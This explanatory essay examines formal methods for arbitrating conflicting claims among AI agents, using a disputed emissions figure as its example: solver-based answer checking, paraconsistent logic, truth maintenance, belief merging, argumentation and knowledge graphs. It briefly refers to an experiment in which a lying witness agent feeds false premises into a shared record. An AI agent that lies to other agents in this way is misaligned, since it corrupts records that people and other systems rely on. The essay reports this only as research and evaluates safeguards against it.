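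But the policy also lets visitors buy $15 of credit for $9. Using credit cuts her discount to 25%, so the fee before tax rises to $38.125. After the $15 credit, she owes $23.125 in cash, plus the $9 she paid for the credit. With tax, the total is about $35.34, and she can go in. The service returned "satisfiable", its term for a claim that the rules allow but don't imply, and gave one scenario in which she gets in and one in which she doesn't. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, had accepted the chatbot's answer as valid.

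The service can also return a result without a logical verdict. By default it translates each answer three times and uses the solver to compare the translations. If they don't all support the same inference, it reports the translation as ambiguous. If the policy model has no variables for the answer's content, it reports that it has no translation.

In the main test, An and colleagues used 563 answers to questions about policy documents. Of these, 377 were correct. The other 186 were answers that the documents couldn't support or that the researchers had made incorrect, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing the claim. They ran each item three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. No human had corrected the policy models.

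| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations that must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |

Amazon's headline claim is "soundness" above 99%. An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions gives 99.4%. A checker that never approved anything would score 100%. The researchers acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and report that the service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. They consider this the right trade-off for banks or hospitals, where a wrong approval can do more harm than a referral to a human.

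For a shared record, the last column of the table matters more, because other agents will rely on whatever the checker approves. Its values also depend on the share of incoming claims that are correct, which was about two thirds in this test. If only 100 of every 1,000 claims were correct and the error rates stayed the same, the service would approve about 15 correct claims and 16 wrong ones, so more than half of the new entries would be false.

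With a single translation, the service had about the same share of wrong approvals as the three model judges and approved fewer correct answers. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also nearly half of the correct ones.

If the translations had erred independently, all three would almost never have supported the same wrong approval. But they all used the same policy model, so any mistake in it would affect all three. The translating models may also misread the same sentences in the same way, as Kohli's nine judges often did. If all three wrongly took "shall not exceed 50" to mean the monthly mean, the translation would still get a perfect confidence score.

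In a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers after human correction, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong ones, down from 2. The corrections took several hours of work, and about two thirds of the test items weren't held out from that process, so the improvement may be partly due to fitting the test.

Some of that work was interpretation. Under the policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it's unclear whether this includes passengers who then took the flight. A solver can't find the answer in the text. Whoever corrects the policy model has to choose, and the service will then apply that choice to every passenger. An and colleagues also list unstated time periods, the problem with the permit, among the causes of wrong formalizations.

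The service's feedback can also improve the claims. In a test with policies from six businesses, a language model revised its rejected answers using the scenarios the solver returned. After three rounds, the service judged 46% of the answers valid, up from 9%. Since the service did the judging, this doesn't show that the answers became true. Most of the gain came from answers that had lacked necessary context. In the plant case, an agent might revise its claim to "The plant broke its limit in March if the limit applies to single days and the figure for 14 March is right". This is weaker than the original claim but much safer to record, provided later agents keep the conditions when they repeat it.

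### Errors that the solver never sees

In *Divide and Translate*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2024) attribute the difficulty with such systems to the translation step. A sound solver gives a mathematically correct answer to whatever problem it receives, so if the model mistranslates the original problem, the system answers the mistranslated version.

How often this happens depends heavily on the sentences. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates requirements into a logic for sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Several language models each propose a formula. Software then finds where the formulas differ in meaning, and the models use these differences to converge on one. The system translated 96.4% of sentences correctly on one strict test set and 100% on another.

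But the researchers had first removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, so the high scores apply to sentences with a reasonably clear translation. This is a sensible way to measure a translator, since a system can't be right or wrong about a sentence with no agreed meaning. The scores give little indication of how the system would do with the permit, which might well have been among the sentences removed.

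When the researchers turned to law, the main limitation was vocabulary, because the basic statements available for building formulas didn't cover the law's content. Amazon's service had a similar problem. An and colleagues found that when it reported no translation or an ambiguous one, revising the policy model usually helped more than revising the answer. A better translator won't help if the plant's record has no term for daily emissions.

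Software verification has the same weakness in more places. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) proposes a workflow in which AI agents translate a program, the property it should have, and the documentation of its environment into a language a verifier can process. The paper warns against treating the result as end-to-end verification, because nobody has formally established that all the translations are faithful. For the plant, the permit, the sensor log and the agent's sentence would each have to be translated into formulas, and the solver would check the formulas but not the translations.

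### A check that anyone can repeat

These errors are serious, but a human inspector or a panel of models can also misread the permit, and may leave no formula that would reveal the mistake. The strongest argument for logic as an arbiter is that its verdicts don't depend on who submits the derivation. If the contractor's agent submits one, the regulator can run a checker she chose on her own computer, and the result will be the same as if the most trusted agent in the system had submitted it.

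Formal checking avoids several of the difficulties with authority and voting. The orchestrator can tell whether the argument is valid without estimating the contractor's reliability, and counting copies of a proof adds nothing. An agent can still lie about a premise, as the key witness did in Yan and colleagues' experiment, but it can't make the checker accept an invalid inference. If two parties get different verdicts, they can compare their formulas and find the one they disagree about. In the plant case, this would immediately show whether they disagreed about the figures 52 and 48 or about the meaning of "exceed".

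A solver gives the same verdict each time it receives the same formulas, but a language model may translate the same sentence into different formulas on another run. An and colleagues tested every item three times for this reason. To make a verdict repeatable, the record has to store the formulas along with the claim.

A related argument is that ordinary software should replace language models wherever they are checking something that has an exact answer. A second model that reviews the first model's work may misread the same source or share the same assumptions. For many questions, no such judgment is necessary. A program can establish whether:

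- the figure 48 appears in the contractor's report;
- the report is the same file that the contractor signed;
- its date falls after the end of March;
- the entries from the other two agents repeat its wording;
- 48 is less than 50.

When such a program goes wrong, an engineer can usually find and correct the faulty rule. It's much harder to find out why a language model misjudged a document.

These checks establish only narrow facts, though. A contractor who made up the figure could still sign the file, date it correctly and pass every test. Failing a check is often a good reason to reject an entry, but passing them all is a weaker reason to accept it. The checks work best as a filter that removes broken entries and marks whatever the rules don't cover as "unresolved". A person or model must then decide the harder questions, such as what "exceed" means.

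Wright (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, gives logic a much larger role. He proposes an AI system that never asserts anything it internally contradicts, accepts the logical consequences of whatever it accepts, and stores its justifications on a blockchain so that others can audit them. The paper describes a design and does not report on an existing system.

Consistency alone can't settle which claim is true, because a record that contains only 52 is consistent, and so is one that contains only 48. Wright therefore also requires justification, and suggests that a system might accept a claim when its probability reaches 95%. This fits badly with his requirement that the system accept the logical consequences of the claims it holds. Suppose the record holds 20 independent claims, each with a probability of exactly 95%. The system must then also accept that all 20 are true, although the probability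 of that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A system that reasons from many probable premises needs to track how the uncertainty accumulates, and checking only whether a conclusion follows doesn't do that.

### A guard over the team's record

Logic could also control what agents do with the record. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi et al., 2026) proposes a system in which language models suggest actions but can't carry them out. A symbolic component holds the system's authoritative state, an exact record of which agent knows what. Another component, the Symbolic Guard, permits or denies each proposed action by checking it against this state rather than a language model's summary of it. When the Guard denies an action, it reports which condition failed.

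Their example has three agents, each of which starts with one secret. When two agents call each other, they exchange all the secrets they know. A language model proposes a call between agents *a* and *b* on the condition that *a* doesn't know *b*'s secret. The Guard finds that the condition holds and permits the call. If the model proposes the same call again under the same condition, the Guard denies it because *a* now knows the secret.

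Agents in this model can also be uncertain. Each gives a positive weight to every history of calls that fits what it has observed, and knows only what is true in all of those histories. Nasiri and colleagues prove that changing the weights never changes the Guard's verdict, as long as they all stay above zero. If the Guard applied this standard to the plant, an inspector who was 99% sure that the sensor had read too high wouldn't count as knowing it, because the inspector couldn't rule out the alternative.

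They also prove that a program can always work out the Guard's verdict when the conditions are written in a restricted language. That language can express "*a* knows that *b* has learned *c*'s secret", but not "*a* knows that *b* knows that *c* has learned *d*'s secret".

These theorems cover only calls in which agents exchange secrets. The design also includes messages and announcements, but Nasiri and colleagues give no formal rules for them. Such rules would need a language for expressing the content and a policy on truth and ambiguity. The plant dispute consists entirely of messages without such rules. In the formal model, no agent can pass on a false secret, so the Guard never has to choose between 52 and 48.

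Nasiri and colleagues specify the system but report no experiments with it. They describe its expected effects on the language models as hypotheses and say that implementation and testing are under way. Even the proofs would apply to a working version only if its software represented the state and interpreted the rules exactly as the formal model does.

The design does have a clear rule for human intervention. If the Guard denies a request for an exception, the system sends it to a designated reviewer. She can authorise a new action or change a rule, but her approval doesn't make a failed condition true, and the new action also has to go through the Guard. Suppose the plant's record required a calibration certificate before it accepted any monthly mean, and the letter was due but no certificate was available. The reviewer could create a separate category for provisional figures and let the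 orchestrator enter 48 there, but she couldn't make the record show that the certificate existed.

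## How symbolic systems handle conflicting testimony

A solver can work with the plant's record as long as the record holds one figure for March. If the orchestrator enters both 52 and 48, the premises contradict each other, and classical logic then allows anyone to prove anything. For example:

1. The mean was above 50. (The sensor agent's report implies this.)
2. The mean was not above 50. (The contractor's report implies this.)
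3. Either the mean was above 50 or the inspector took a bribe. (This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement is true if either part is.)
4. The inspector took a bribe. (This follows from lines 2 and 3, because one part of line 3 must hold and line 2 rules out the first.)

Neither source mentioned a bribe. Similar steps would prove that the inspector didn't take one, that the plant exceeded its limit, and that it didn't. Logicians call this explosion. A language model that read both figures probably wouldn't accuse the inspector, so this mainly endangers systems that rely on a solver. Such a system could check for contradictions first and give no verdicts if it finds one, but then one disputed figure would stop it from answering questions about any other plant in the same record.

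### Four values instead of two

The philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a different logic for this situation in "How a computer should think" (1977). He had in mind a machine that must reason from incomplete or contradictory information, such as statements from several sources that disagree. Each claim gets one of four values:

- **True:** at least one source asserts it and none denies it.
- **False:** at least one source denies it and none asserts it.
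- **Both:** some source asserts it and some source denies it.
- **Neither:** no source asserts or denies it.

These values describe the reports the machine has received, so a claim can have the value True and still be false. "The March mean was above 50" gets the value Both, and would get it even without the two agents that repeat the contractor's figure, since the values don't depend on how many sources are on each side. A lying witness like the one in Yan and colleagues' experiment could change a claim from True to Both, but couldn't change it to False while an honest source still asserted it.

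The machine treats two claims joined by "and" as asserted if both are asserted, and as denied if at least one is denied.

| and | True | False | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | True | False | Both | Neither |
| **False** | False | False | False | False |
| **Both** | Both | False | Both | False |
| **Neither** | Neither | False | False | Neither |

Surprisingly, joining a Both statement to a Neither statement with "and" gives False. Suppose the plant may have had an exemption in March, but no source has reported whether it did. "The mean was above 50" is Both, "the limit applied" is Neither, and so "the mean was above 50 and the limit applied" is False. This follows from Belnap's definitions, because the contractor's report denies the first part and no source asserts the second. But an agent that took "False" in its everyday sense would tell the regulator that the plant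 had complied.

With four values, the proof about the bribe fails at line 4. Suppose the inspector denies taking a bribe and no source says she took one. Lines 2 and 3 are asserted, and may also be denied, but line 4 is only denied. The last step can therefore lead from asserted claims to one that no source supports. A logic that blocks explosion is called paraconsistent.

The blocked step is often useful. If a maintenance log shows that either the sensor or the contractor's instrument was faulty, and a later test clears the contractor's instrument, most people would conclude that the sensor was faulty. Belnap's logic doesn't allow this conclusion, because another source might still assert that the contractor's instrument was faulty.

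The drafting agent also can't put Belnap's value "Both" in a letter that needs a figure. To choose a figure, it would have to rank the sensor against the contractor, and Belnap's values don't rank sources.

### A language model as the source

In *Sound and Complete Neuro-symbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) use a language model to supply the truth values. They ask the model separately whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it. The claim gets the value Both if the model does both, and Neither if it does neither. The logic they use also has a value for failed replies, but every reply in their experiments was usable. Without failed replies, "and" works exactly as in the table above.

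Allen and colleagues give the example of the claim that America was discovered in 1492. The model neither verified the claim, because people had reached America earlier, nor refuted it, because it is right from a European perspective. They interpret the resulting Neither as a gap in the model's knowledge. But the model seems to have had the relevant history, and the uncertainty was about the meaning of "discovered". Similarly, a model that had all the daily readings might return Neither for "the plant broke its limit" because it was unclear what counts as breaking the limit, and the value alone wouldn't show whether a measurement or a definition was missing.

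The researchers tested the method on two sets of 400 questions with proposed answers, half of them correct. One set came from GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and the other from SimpleQA, which has short factual ones. They compared the method with asking the model whether each answer was true or false. The score is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, falls with both missed cases and false alarms, and gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight.

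| Questions | Models | One question | Verify and refute | Share answered by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Larger | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| GPQA | Smaller | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50.4% |
| SimpleQA | Larger | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |
| SimpleQA | Smaller | 0.570 | 0.624 | 49.9% |

The scores in the third and fourth columns cover different sets of questions, because the second method gave no answer when the value was Both or Neither, and its score counts only the questions it answered. If those were easier on average, part of the improvement comes from leaving out the hard ones. A fairer comparison would let the single-question method skip the same number of questions, perhaps those on which the model was least confident. The second method also used about twice as many tokens.

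About 30% of the items received the value Both, which is hard to reconcile with Belnap's reading of it as a conflict between sources, because the only source here was one model that had both verified and refuted the same answer. In one set of SimpleQA results, GPT models returned Both 59.0% of the time and Claude models 19.6%. A system that used the value to find disputed claims would therefore flag very different numbers of them depending on whose models it used.

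Allen and colleagues prove that using the language model preserves the soundness and completeness of the logic. Proof rules are sound if they never lead from premises that count as true under some assignment of values to a conclusion that doesn't, whether or not the premises are in fact true. They are complete if they can derive everything that follows from the premises. Earlier theorems had established both properties for every possible assignment, and a model's answers are one such assignment, provided that the system stores each answer so that it can't change during a proof. The theorem would therefore hold even if the values were chosen at random.

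The 2025 paper described a design without a complete implementation. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) extended it, built a working version, and tested it on 28 general rules and 200 facts about drugs. Some of the rules were deliberately false, such as one stating that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements, asked GPT-4o about each, and found 92 conflicts. These included one for each of 25 opioids that a false rule had labelled non-addictive. None of the conflicts caused an explosion, so the remaining conclusions stayed usable.

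A conflict between a rule and the model doesn't show which is wrong, though here the researchers knew because they had planted the errors. The model could also draw on what it had learned about well-known drugs, but Allen and colleagues point out that it has no basis for judging whether "compound7" is addictive, and should return Neither. It would also have no basis for judging the plant's March mean. The system could retrieve relevant documents for the model to read, but for the plant these would be the same two conflicting reports.

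### Recording what each claim rests on

Belnap's values show that two reports conflict, but not which other entries depend on them. Truth maintenance systems record those dependencies. In the version Jon Doyle published in 1979, a program stores each belief with its justifications. If someone withdraws an assumption, the program also withdraws every belief that no longer has a justification. When it finds a contradiction, it traces the justifications back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one.

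Johan de Kleer's 1986 version doesn't have to choose straight away. It labels each claim with the smallest sets of assumptions that would support it, and keeps a list of sets that can't hold together. The plant's record could use four assumptions:

- *S*: the sensor read correctly throughout March.
- *C*: the contractor's figure is correct.
- *M*: the permit limits the monthly mean.
- *D*: the permit limits every single day.

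| Claim | Sets of assumptions that support it |
|---|---|
| The mean was 52 | {*S*} |
| The mean was 48 | {*C*} |
| The plant broke its limit | {*S*, *M*} or {*S*, *D*} |
| The plant kept within its limit | {*C*, *M*} |

*S* and *C* cannot both be true, nor can *M* and *D* if the permit has only one meaning. *C* and *D* can both be true, but together they support neither verdict, because the monthly figure does not determine the figures for individual days.

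The labels also handle the copied reports. If the two agents that repeat the contractor's figure enter it with the label {*C*}, they add no support, and all three entries lose their support if *C* is withdrawn. If the technician's notes show that the sensor read high before 20 March, the orchestrator can withdraw *S*. The figure of 52 and the claim of a breach then lose their support, as does any letter that relied on them. This doesn't establish that the plant complied, because that claim still depends on both *C* and *M*.

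Michael Huhns and David Bridgeland extended truth maintenance to several agents in 1991. Each agent keeps its own beliefs and justifications. Agents can differ on private beliefs but must agree on whether to hold the ones they share. An agent marks whether it can justify a shared belief itself or has taken it from another agent, and at least one agent that shares the belief must be able to justify it. This prevents two agents from each believing "the mean was 48" only because the other does.

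None of these systems can determine whether to give up *S* or *C*. The list of incompatible sets only rules out keeping both, so someone has to rank the assumptions. The systems also need accurate labels. If software enters the two copied reports as new measurements, it will give them their own assumptions, and the system will still accept the reports after giving up *C*.

### A dependency map for conversations

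He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, apply truth maintenance to conversations between people and language models. Their system checks whether a model's next statement rests on claims abandoned earlier in the conversation. A language model, the Interpreter, labels each utterance with one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesising, undermining and revising. A symbolic program then updates a map of which claims rest on which others and whether each is still in good standing. A statement passes the check if it and every claim it rests on, directly or indirectly, are in good standing.

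If someone withdraws a premise, the program follows the links in the other direction to find the conclusions that depended on it. He and colleagues tested this on 64 scenarios taken from case files, using correct dependency maps. The program identified exactly the right conclusions in all 64, as their theorem guarantees. But the improvement over a model alone was small. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it received only the relevant chain of reasoning. When it received the whole file of about 51,000 tokens, it got 61 right and included one step too many in each of the other three. The program's clearer advantage was speed, since it answered in under a microsecond without calling a language model.

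Keeping the map made a larger difference when models had to answer questions after the facts changed. In the ReviseQA benchmark, a model judges the same conclusion again after each of seven changes to the premises. GPT-4o alone got all seven right in 16.1% of scenarios, and in 34.8% when it was given the premises the program had kept. Even with that help, it made at least one mistake in about two thirds of scenarios. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 0.8% to 20.2%.

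In long, open-ended conversations, the system scored slightly lower than ordinary document retrieval when every relevant premise still stood (0.347 against 0.353), but higher when the conversation had revised a premise (0.249 against 0.202). These conversations came with no list of changes, so the Interpreter had to find them in the text.

The Interpreter is the weak point, just as the translating model is when a solver checks claims. On ReviseQA, where the changes are explicit, it registered 4,355 of 4,361 relevant removals. But the researchers also tested it on a 13-turn conversation they wrote, in which three engineers look for the cause of a system failure. With the most helpful prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled turns exactly right 63% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time on the four turns where the standing of a claim or the set of ideas under discussion changed. GPT-4o scored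 52% overall and 50% on those four turns.

The map's rules would also cause trouble in the plant case. He and colleagues prove that no two claims in good standing ever attack each other, but the proof covers only attacks the Interpreter has recorded. If one speaker reports a mean of 52 and another later reports 48 without mentioning the first figure, the rules treat the second report as a further observation, and both can remain in good standing. If the second speaker explicitly contradicts the first, the rules mark the earlier claim as abandoned, so the outcome depends on who objected last rather than on who was better placed to know.

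Another problem is that a claim fails the check if any of its support no longer holds. Suppose the sensor's reading and an independent laboratory test each show a breach, and the record lists both as support for one claim. If the laboratory withdraws its test, the program flags the claim, even though the sensor's reading is enough on its own. De Kleer's labels avoid this because they list alternative sets of support separately. The engineer could get the same result here by entering the claim twice, once for each source.

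### Revising and merging beliefs

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson asked in 1985 how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it accepts something that contradicts them. In their theory, the agent adds the new claim, keeps its beliefs consistent if the new claim is itself consistent, and gives up no more of its old beliefs than it must.

Suppose the record contains three statements: the March mean was 52, the permit limits the monthly mean to 50, and a mean above the permitted limit is a breach. The regulator then rules that the plant did not commit a breach. The three statements can't all stay, but any two of them can. The theory needs a selection rule to choose among the three possible pairs. If the rule ranks one pair highest, the system keeps that pair. If it ranks them equally, the system keeps only statements that appear in every pair, and so loses all three.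 Logic doesn't determine which pair to keep, so someone has to decide whether a sensor reading is easier to give up than a sentence in the permit.

The theory also gives priority to whatever arrives last, which makes sense for a regulator's ruling but not for two competing measurements. If the record received 48 on Monday and 52 on Tuesday, it would end with 52, and in the reverse order it would end with 48.

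Belief merging treats the sources as equals instead. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes it as a search for a compromise that minimises inconsistency across sources. The paper applies the idea to documents that disagree, combining their claims before a language model writes a summary. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez set out a general framework for merging in 2002. In one standard method, the system lists every situation that satisfies certain fixed rules and, for each one, adds up its distances from the sources' beliefs. It then accepts whatever is true in all the situations with the lowest total.

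The three agents whose majority verdicts contradicted each other are a test case. They judged whether the mean was above 50, whether the limit applied and whether the plant broke it. The sensor agent said yes to all three, the permit agent only to the first, and the contractor's agent only to the second. The fixed rule is the definition of a breach that they all accepted. The distance between a situation and an agent's answers is the number of questions on which they differ.

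| Possible situation | Sensor agent | Permit agent | Contractor's agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50, limit applied, breach | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Above 50, limit didn't apply, no breach | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not above 50, limit applied, no breach | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Not above 50, limit didn't apply, no breach | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three situations tie, so the merged record establishes only that the mean was above 50 or the limit applied. Unlike the majority's record, it is consistent, but it doesn't settle whether there was a breach.

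Suppose the engineer now decides not to count the verdict on the breach separately, because it follows from the other two answers. The totals are then 2, 3, 3 and 4. The first situation has the lowest total, so the record shows a breach. The agents' answers and the fixed rule are the same as before, so the result changed only because the engineer measured distance differently.

The result also depends on how the system combines distances. Suppose it merges the four reports of the March mean and measures distance as the difference between two figures. If it minimises the total distance, it gets 48, because three of the four reports give that number. If it removes the two copies first, every figure from 48 to 52 has the same total, so the mean is undecided. If it instead minimises the largest distance to any report, it gets 50 with or without the copies. No source reported that figure, which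 is exactly at the limit.

### Disagreements that more discussion can't remove

Merging assumes that the sources could in principle agree. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization*, propose a way to separate disagreements that agents could resolve from those that arise because one agent can't represent a distinction that another can.

The designer lists the possible situations and, for each agent, groups those that the agent can't tell apart. These groups form the agent's epistemic partition. Each agent assigns probabilities to the situations, but must give equal probability to situations in the same group. A coordinating agent, the critic, forms a target from the average of the others' beliefs. Each agent then moves its beliefs towards a version of the target that it can represent, which is made by averaging the target's probabilities within each of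 the agent's groups.

For the plant, there could be three situations: the monthly mean was above 50, the mean wasn't but at least one day was, or no day was. The sensor agent has daily readings and can tell all three apart. The contractor's agent has only monthly figures, so it treats the last two as one. If the critic's target is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the closest the contractor's agent can get is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Once it holds those probabilities, further debate won't bring it closer. If the single-day interpretation of the permit matters, someone has to give it the daily figures.

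Kostka and Chudziak measure two gaps, one between the agent's belief and the version of the target it can represent, and one between its belief and the full target. If the first gap is large, the agent needs more discussion or better calibration. If the first is small but the second is large, it needs different data or tools. In their example, one agent had outdated knowledge and couldn't distinguish three of four assessments of a technology. After 30 rounds, its second gap was about a thousand times as large as its first.

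The researchers calculated both examples from beliefs and partitions they chose, without running any language models. They acknowledge that it is difficult to work out a real agent's partition from its prompts and tools. The critic's target also comes from the agents, so two small gaps show only that an agent is close to the group's view, which may be wrong.

The rule of equal probabilities is questionable too, because an agent that can't observe which of two situations holds may still have reason to think one more likely. Even without seeing the daily figures, the contractor may know from experience that a month with a mean of 48 nearly always has some day above 50. The rule also makes beliefs depend on how the designer divides the situations. If the designer splits "at least one day was above 50" into "one day" and "several days", the contractor's group has three members, and its probability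 that no day was above 50 falls from 0.25 to about 0.17, even though the agent has learned nothing new about March.

Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Explainable Belief Harmonization under Dynamic Epistemic Partitions*, extend the approach to agents whose abilities change while the system runs. For example, a sensor may lose resolution in the rain, so that two groups of situations merge into one. A logic program finds the beliefs that are no longer allowed and lists the distinctions the agent has lost. Another program then averages the probabilities within the merged group. In 100 random changes, the logic program traced all 673 violations to newly lost distinctions, as the researchers had proved it would.

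That repair suits a sensor's current view of the road better than a record of the past. If the plant's daily sensor failed in April, its agent could no longer distinguish single days, but that would be no reason to discard what it had already learned about 14 March. A system for the plant would need separate partitions for what an agent can observe now and what it could observe earlier.

### Arguments and attacks

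The methods so far don't easily accommodate the inspector's information about the recalibration, because it is a reason to distrust someone else's figure for March, not another figure. Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory of argumentation is well suited to such reasons. It evaluates arguments only by which ones attack which others, regardless of their content.

Take three arguments about the plant:

- *a*: The plant broke its limit, because the sensor gave a mean of 52.
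- *b*: The sensor's figure is unreliable, because someone recalibrated it on 20 March.
- *c*: The recalibration doesn't matter, because the technician's test on that day found that the sensor was already reading correctly.

Argument *b* attacks *a*, and *c* attacks *b*. A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. A conflict-free set is admissible if it attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. A preferred set is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set.

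The sets {*a*} and {*b*} are conflict-free but not admissible, because {*a*} doesn't counterattack *b* and {*b*} doesn't counterattack *c*. The set {*a*, *c*} is admissible, because *c* attacks *b*, and it is the only preferred set. The system therefore accepts the sensor's figure. Without the technician's test, {*b*} would be the only preferred set, and the system would reject *a*. That wouldn't show that the plant complied, because *b* is only a reason to distrust the figure.

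Much of the theory's appeal is that *c* can restore *a*. *Grounded Continuation* uses Dung's definitions but doesn't restore arguments this way. Once someone undermines a claim, the claim stays out of good standing, even if someone else later defeats the objection. Under those rules, the technician's test would answer the inspector's doubt, but the figure of 52 would remain under suspicion until someone entered it again.

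The contractor's report adds a fourth argument, *d*, that the plant stayed within its limit because the mean was 48 and the permit concerns the monthly mean. Arguments *a* and *d* attack each other, so there are now two preferred sets, {*a*, *c*} and {*c*, *d*}. A cautious system accepts only *c*, that the recalibration doesn't matter, because it appears in both sets. A bolder system could pick either set and defend it against every attack.

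An engineer could break the tie by ruling that measurements outrank contractors' reports, so that *d* no longer counts as an attack on *a*. The only preferred set would then be {*a*, *c*}, or {*c*, *d*} under the opposite ruling. The calculation is exact in both cases, but its result depends on which attacks the engineer allowed.

The number of arguments on each side doesn't matter, so the two agents that repeat the contractor's figure can't outvote the sensor. But the copies can still cause trouble if the inspector finds a flaw in the contractor's method and the system records her objection as an attack on the original report only. The copies then remain unanswered until someone notices that the objection applies to them as well.

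Someone also has to judge whether *b* should count as an attack on *a*. People recalibrate sensors routinely, and a routine adjustment may be no reason to doubt the earlier readings. In that case, the arrow from *b* to *a* shouldn't be there, and *a* can be accepted without *c*. The reports of 52 and 48 can't settle this, but the technician's notes from 20 March might.

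## Recorded facts and trusted sources as the arbiter

The technician's notes from 20 March would be good evidence because the technician wrote them before anyone was arguing about the permit. An orchestrator could make this a general policy by accepting only claims it can trace to recorded data or an identified source. It would then need a format for storing claims, fixed meanings for the terms in them, and a list of sources to trust. People disagree about such lists as strongly as they do about individual facts.

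### How a knowledge graph stores a claim

A knowledge graph is a database that stores claims as links between things. Its basic unit is a triple of subject, property and value, such as *plant*, *operator*, *the company that runs it*. The company can have its own entry, so a program can follow links from one claim to the next.

A triple alone often leaves out too much. Vrandečić and Krötzsch (2014), in *Wikidata*, describe how the free database that supplies Wikipedia with structured data handles this. Their example is the statement that Rome has 2,761,477 inhabitants, an estimate for 2010 published by Istat, Italy's statistics office. Wikidata lets editors attach further properties to the statement itself. Qualifiers give its context, such as the date, and references identify the sources that support it. Without qualifiers, editors would soon need a separate property, such as "estimated population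 in 2010", for every year and method.

The sensor agent's claim could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The plant |
| Property | Mean emissions |
| Value | 52 |
| Qualifiers | Period: March; method: fixed sensor |
| Reference | The sensor agent's report |

In Wikidata, the contractor's figure would be a second statement with the value 48 and its own reference. An editor could also list the two agents that repeat the figure as references, and it would then seem to have three sources. Wikidata stores references but doesn't record provenance automatically, so editors would have to notice that the two agents are repeating the contractor's figure. In February 2014, about 65% of Wikidata's statements had a source.

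The format also lets editors record that a value is unknown, like the day the writer Ambrose Bierce died, or that there is no value, as with Angela Merkel's children. For the plant, this would distinguish a sensor that has no calibration certificate from one for which nobody has entered a certificate yet.

A badly chosen format can introduce errors. In Freebase, a database that preceded Wikidata, an object's types determined what data it could have. Einstein had to be given the type "musical artist" before he could be linked to recordings of his speeches. Wikidata allows any property on any object, and its contributors decide which properties exist. If the plant's record has no property for recalibration, someone has to add one before the inspector can enter what she knows.

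### What counts as revenue

An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things a system recognises, with their definitions and relations. TechTarget's *Data ontologies are foundational for usable AI outputs* describes two problems that companies use ontologies to solve. The same person may be a "customer" in a sales system and a "counterparty" in a fraud-detection system, so a program doesn't link the records. One word can also have different meanings in different systems, as "revenue" often does.

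Suppose a company signs a one-year contract for $120,000 on 1 December. Its sales system counts the whole amount as December revenue, while its accounting system counts only the $10,000 earned that month. An agent that queries the sales system will contradict one that queries the accounting system, although each reports its database correctly. If the ontology defines revenue as the amount earned in the period, December revenue from the contract is $10,000.

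The company has settled the dispute by choosing what the word will mean. Nobody learned anything new about December, since both systems already had the contract. The sales figure may still correctly answer another question, such as how much new business the company won. An ontology with separate terms for "bookings" and "earned revenue" would keep both figures and remove the contradiction.

An ontology could define "exceed" in the permit in the same way, though the plant's engineer has less standing to choose that definition than a company has to define its own revenue. It might also explain the two figures for March. Suppose the plant was idle and emitted nothing for about 57 of the month's 744 hours. A mean of 52 over its running hours would then correspond to a mean of 48 over the whole month. Both reports could be accurate, and the parties would only need to agree on which hours count.

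Sharing a vocabulary doesn't guarantee this agreement. Guha, McCool and Fikes (2004) found in *Contexts for the Semantic Web* that websites can use the same data model and vocabulary but still differ subtly in how they use terms and what they assume. Both reports could use the property "mean emissions" without stating which hours it covers.

Definitions seem to help language models find answers. TechTarget cites a 2024 study in which models that queried ordinary databases were right 16.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 54.2% with a knowledge graph based on an ontology, and to 72.55% when software also checked the queries against the ontology. More than a quarter of the questions still didn't get a correct answer, though newer models may do better.

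### One official value or several attributed ones

If 52 and 48 really conflict, the designer can have the record give one official value or keep both with their sources. MemClaw, the memory service that Margalit and colleagues tested, gives one official value. When a new entry gives a different value for the same subject and property, software marks the older entry as outdated, and searches for active entries no longer return it.

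This worked in all 90 test runs in which both entries got into the record. But the near-duplicate filter rejected 206 of 400 attempted writes, so the service registered the conflict in only 49% of all runs. Repetitive wording in the test data may have caused some of the rejections.

The service also checks for conflicts only in properties it treats as having a single value. In an early version of the test, Margalit and colleagues used a property that the service didn't treat as single-valued, so the check never ran. Whoever sets up the properties therefore determines which claims can contradict each other.

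Accepting the newest entry makes sense for a question such as "Where does the billing service run?", because the answer may have changed, but not for the March mean, which can't change after March.

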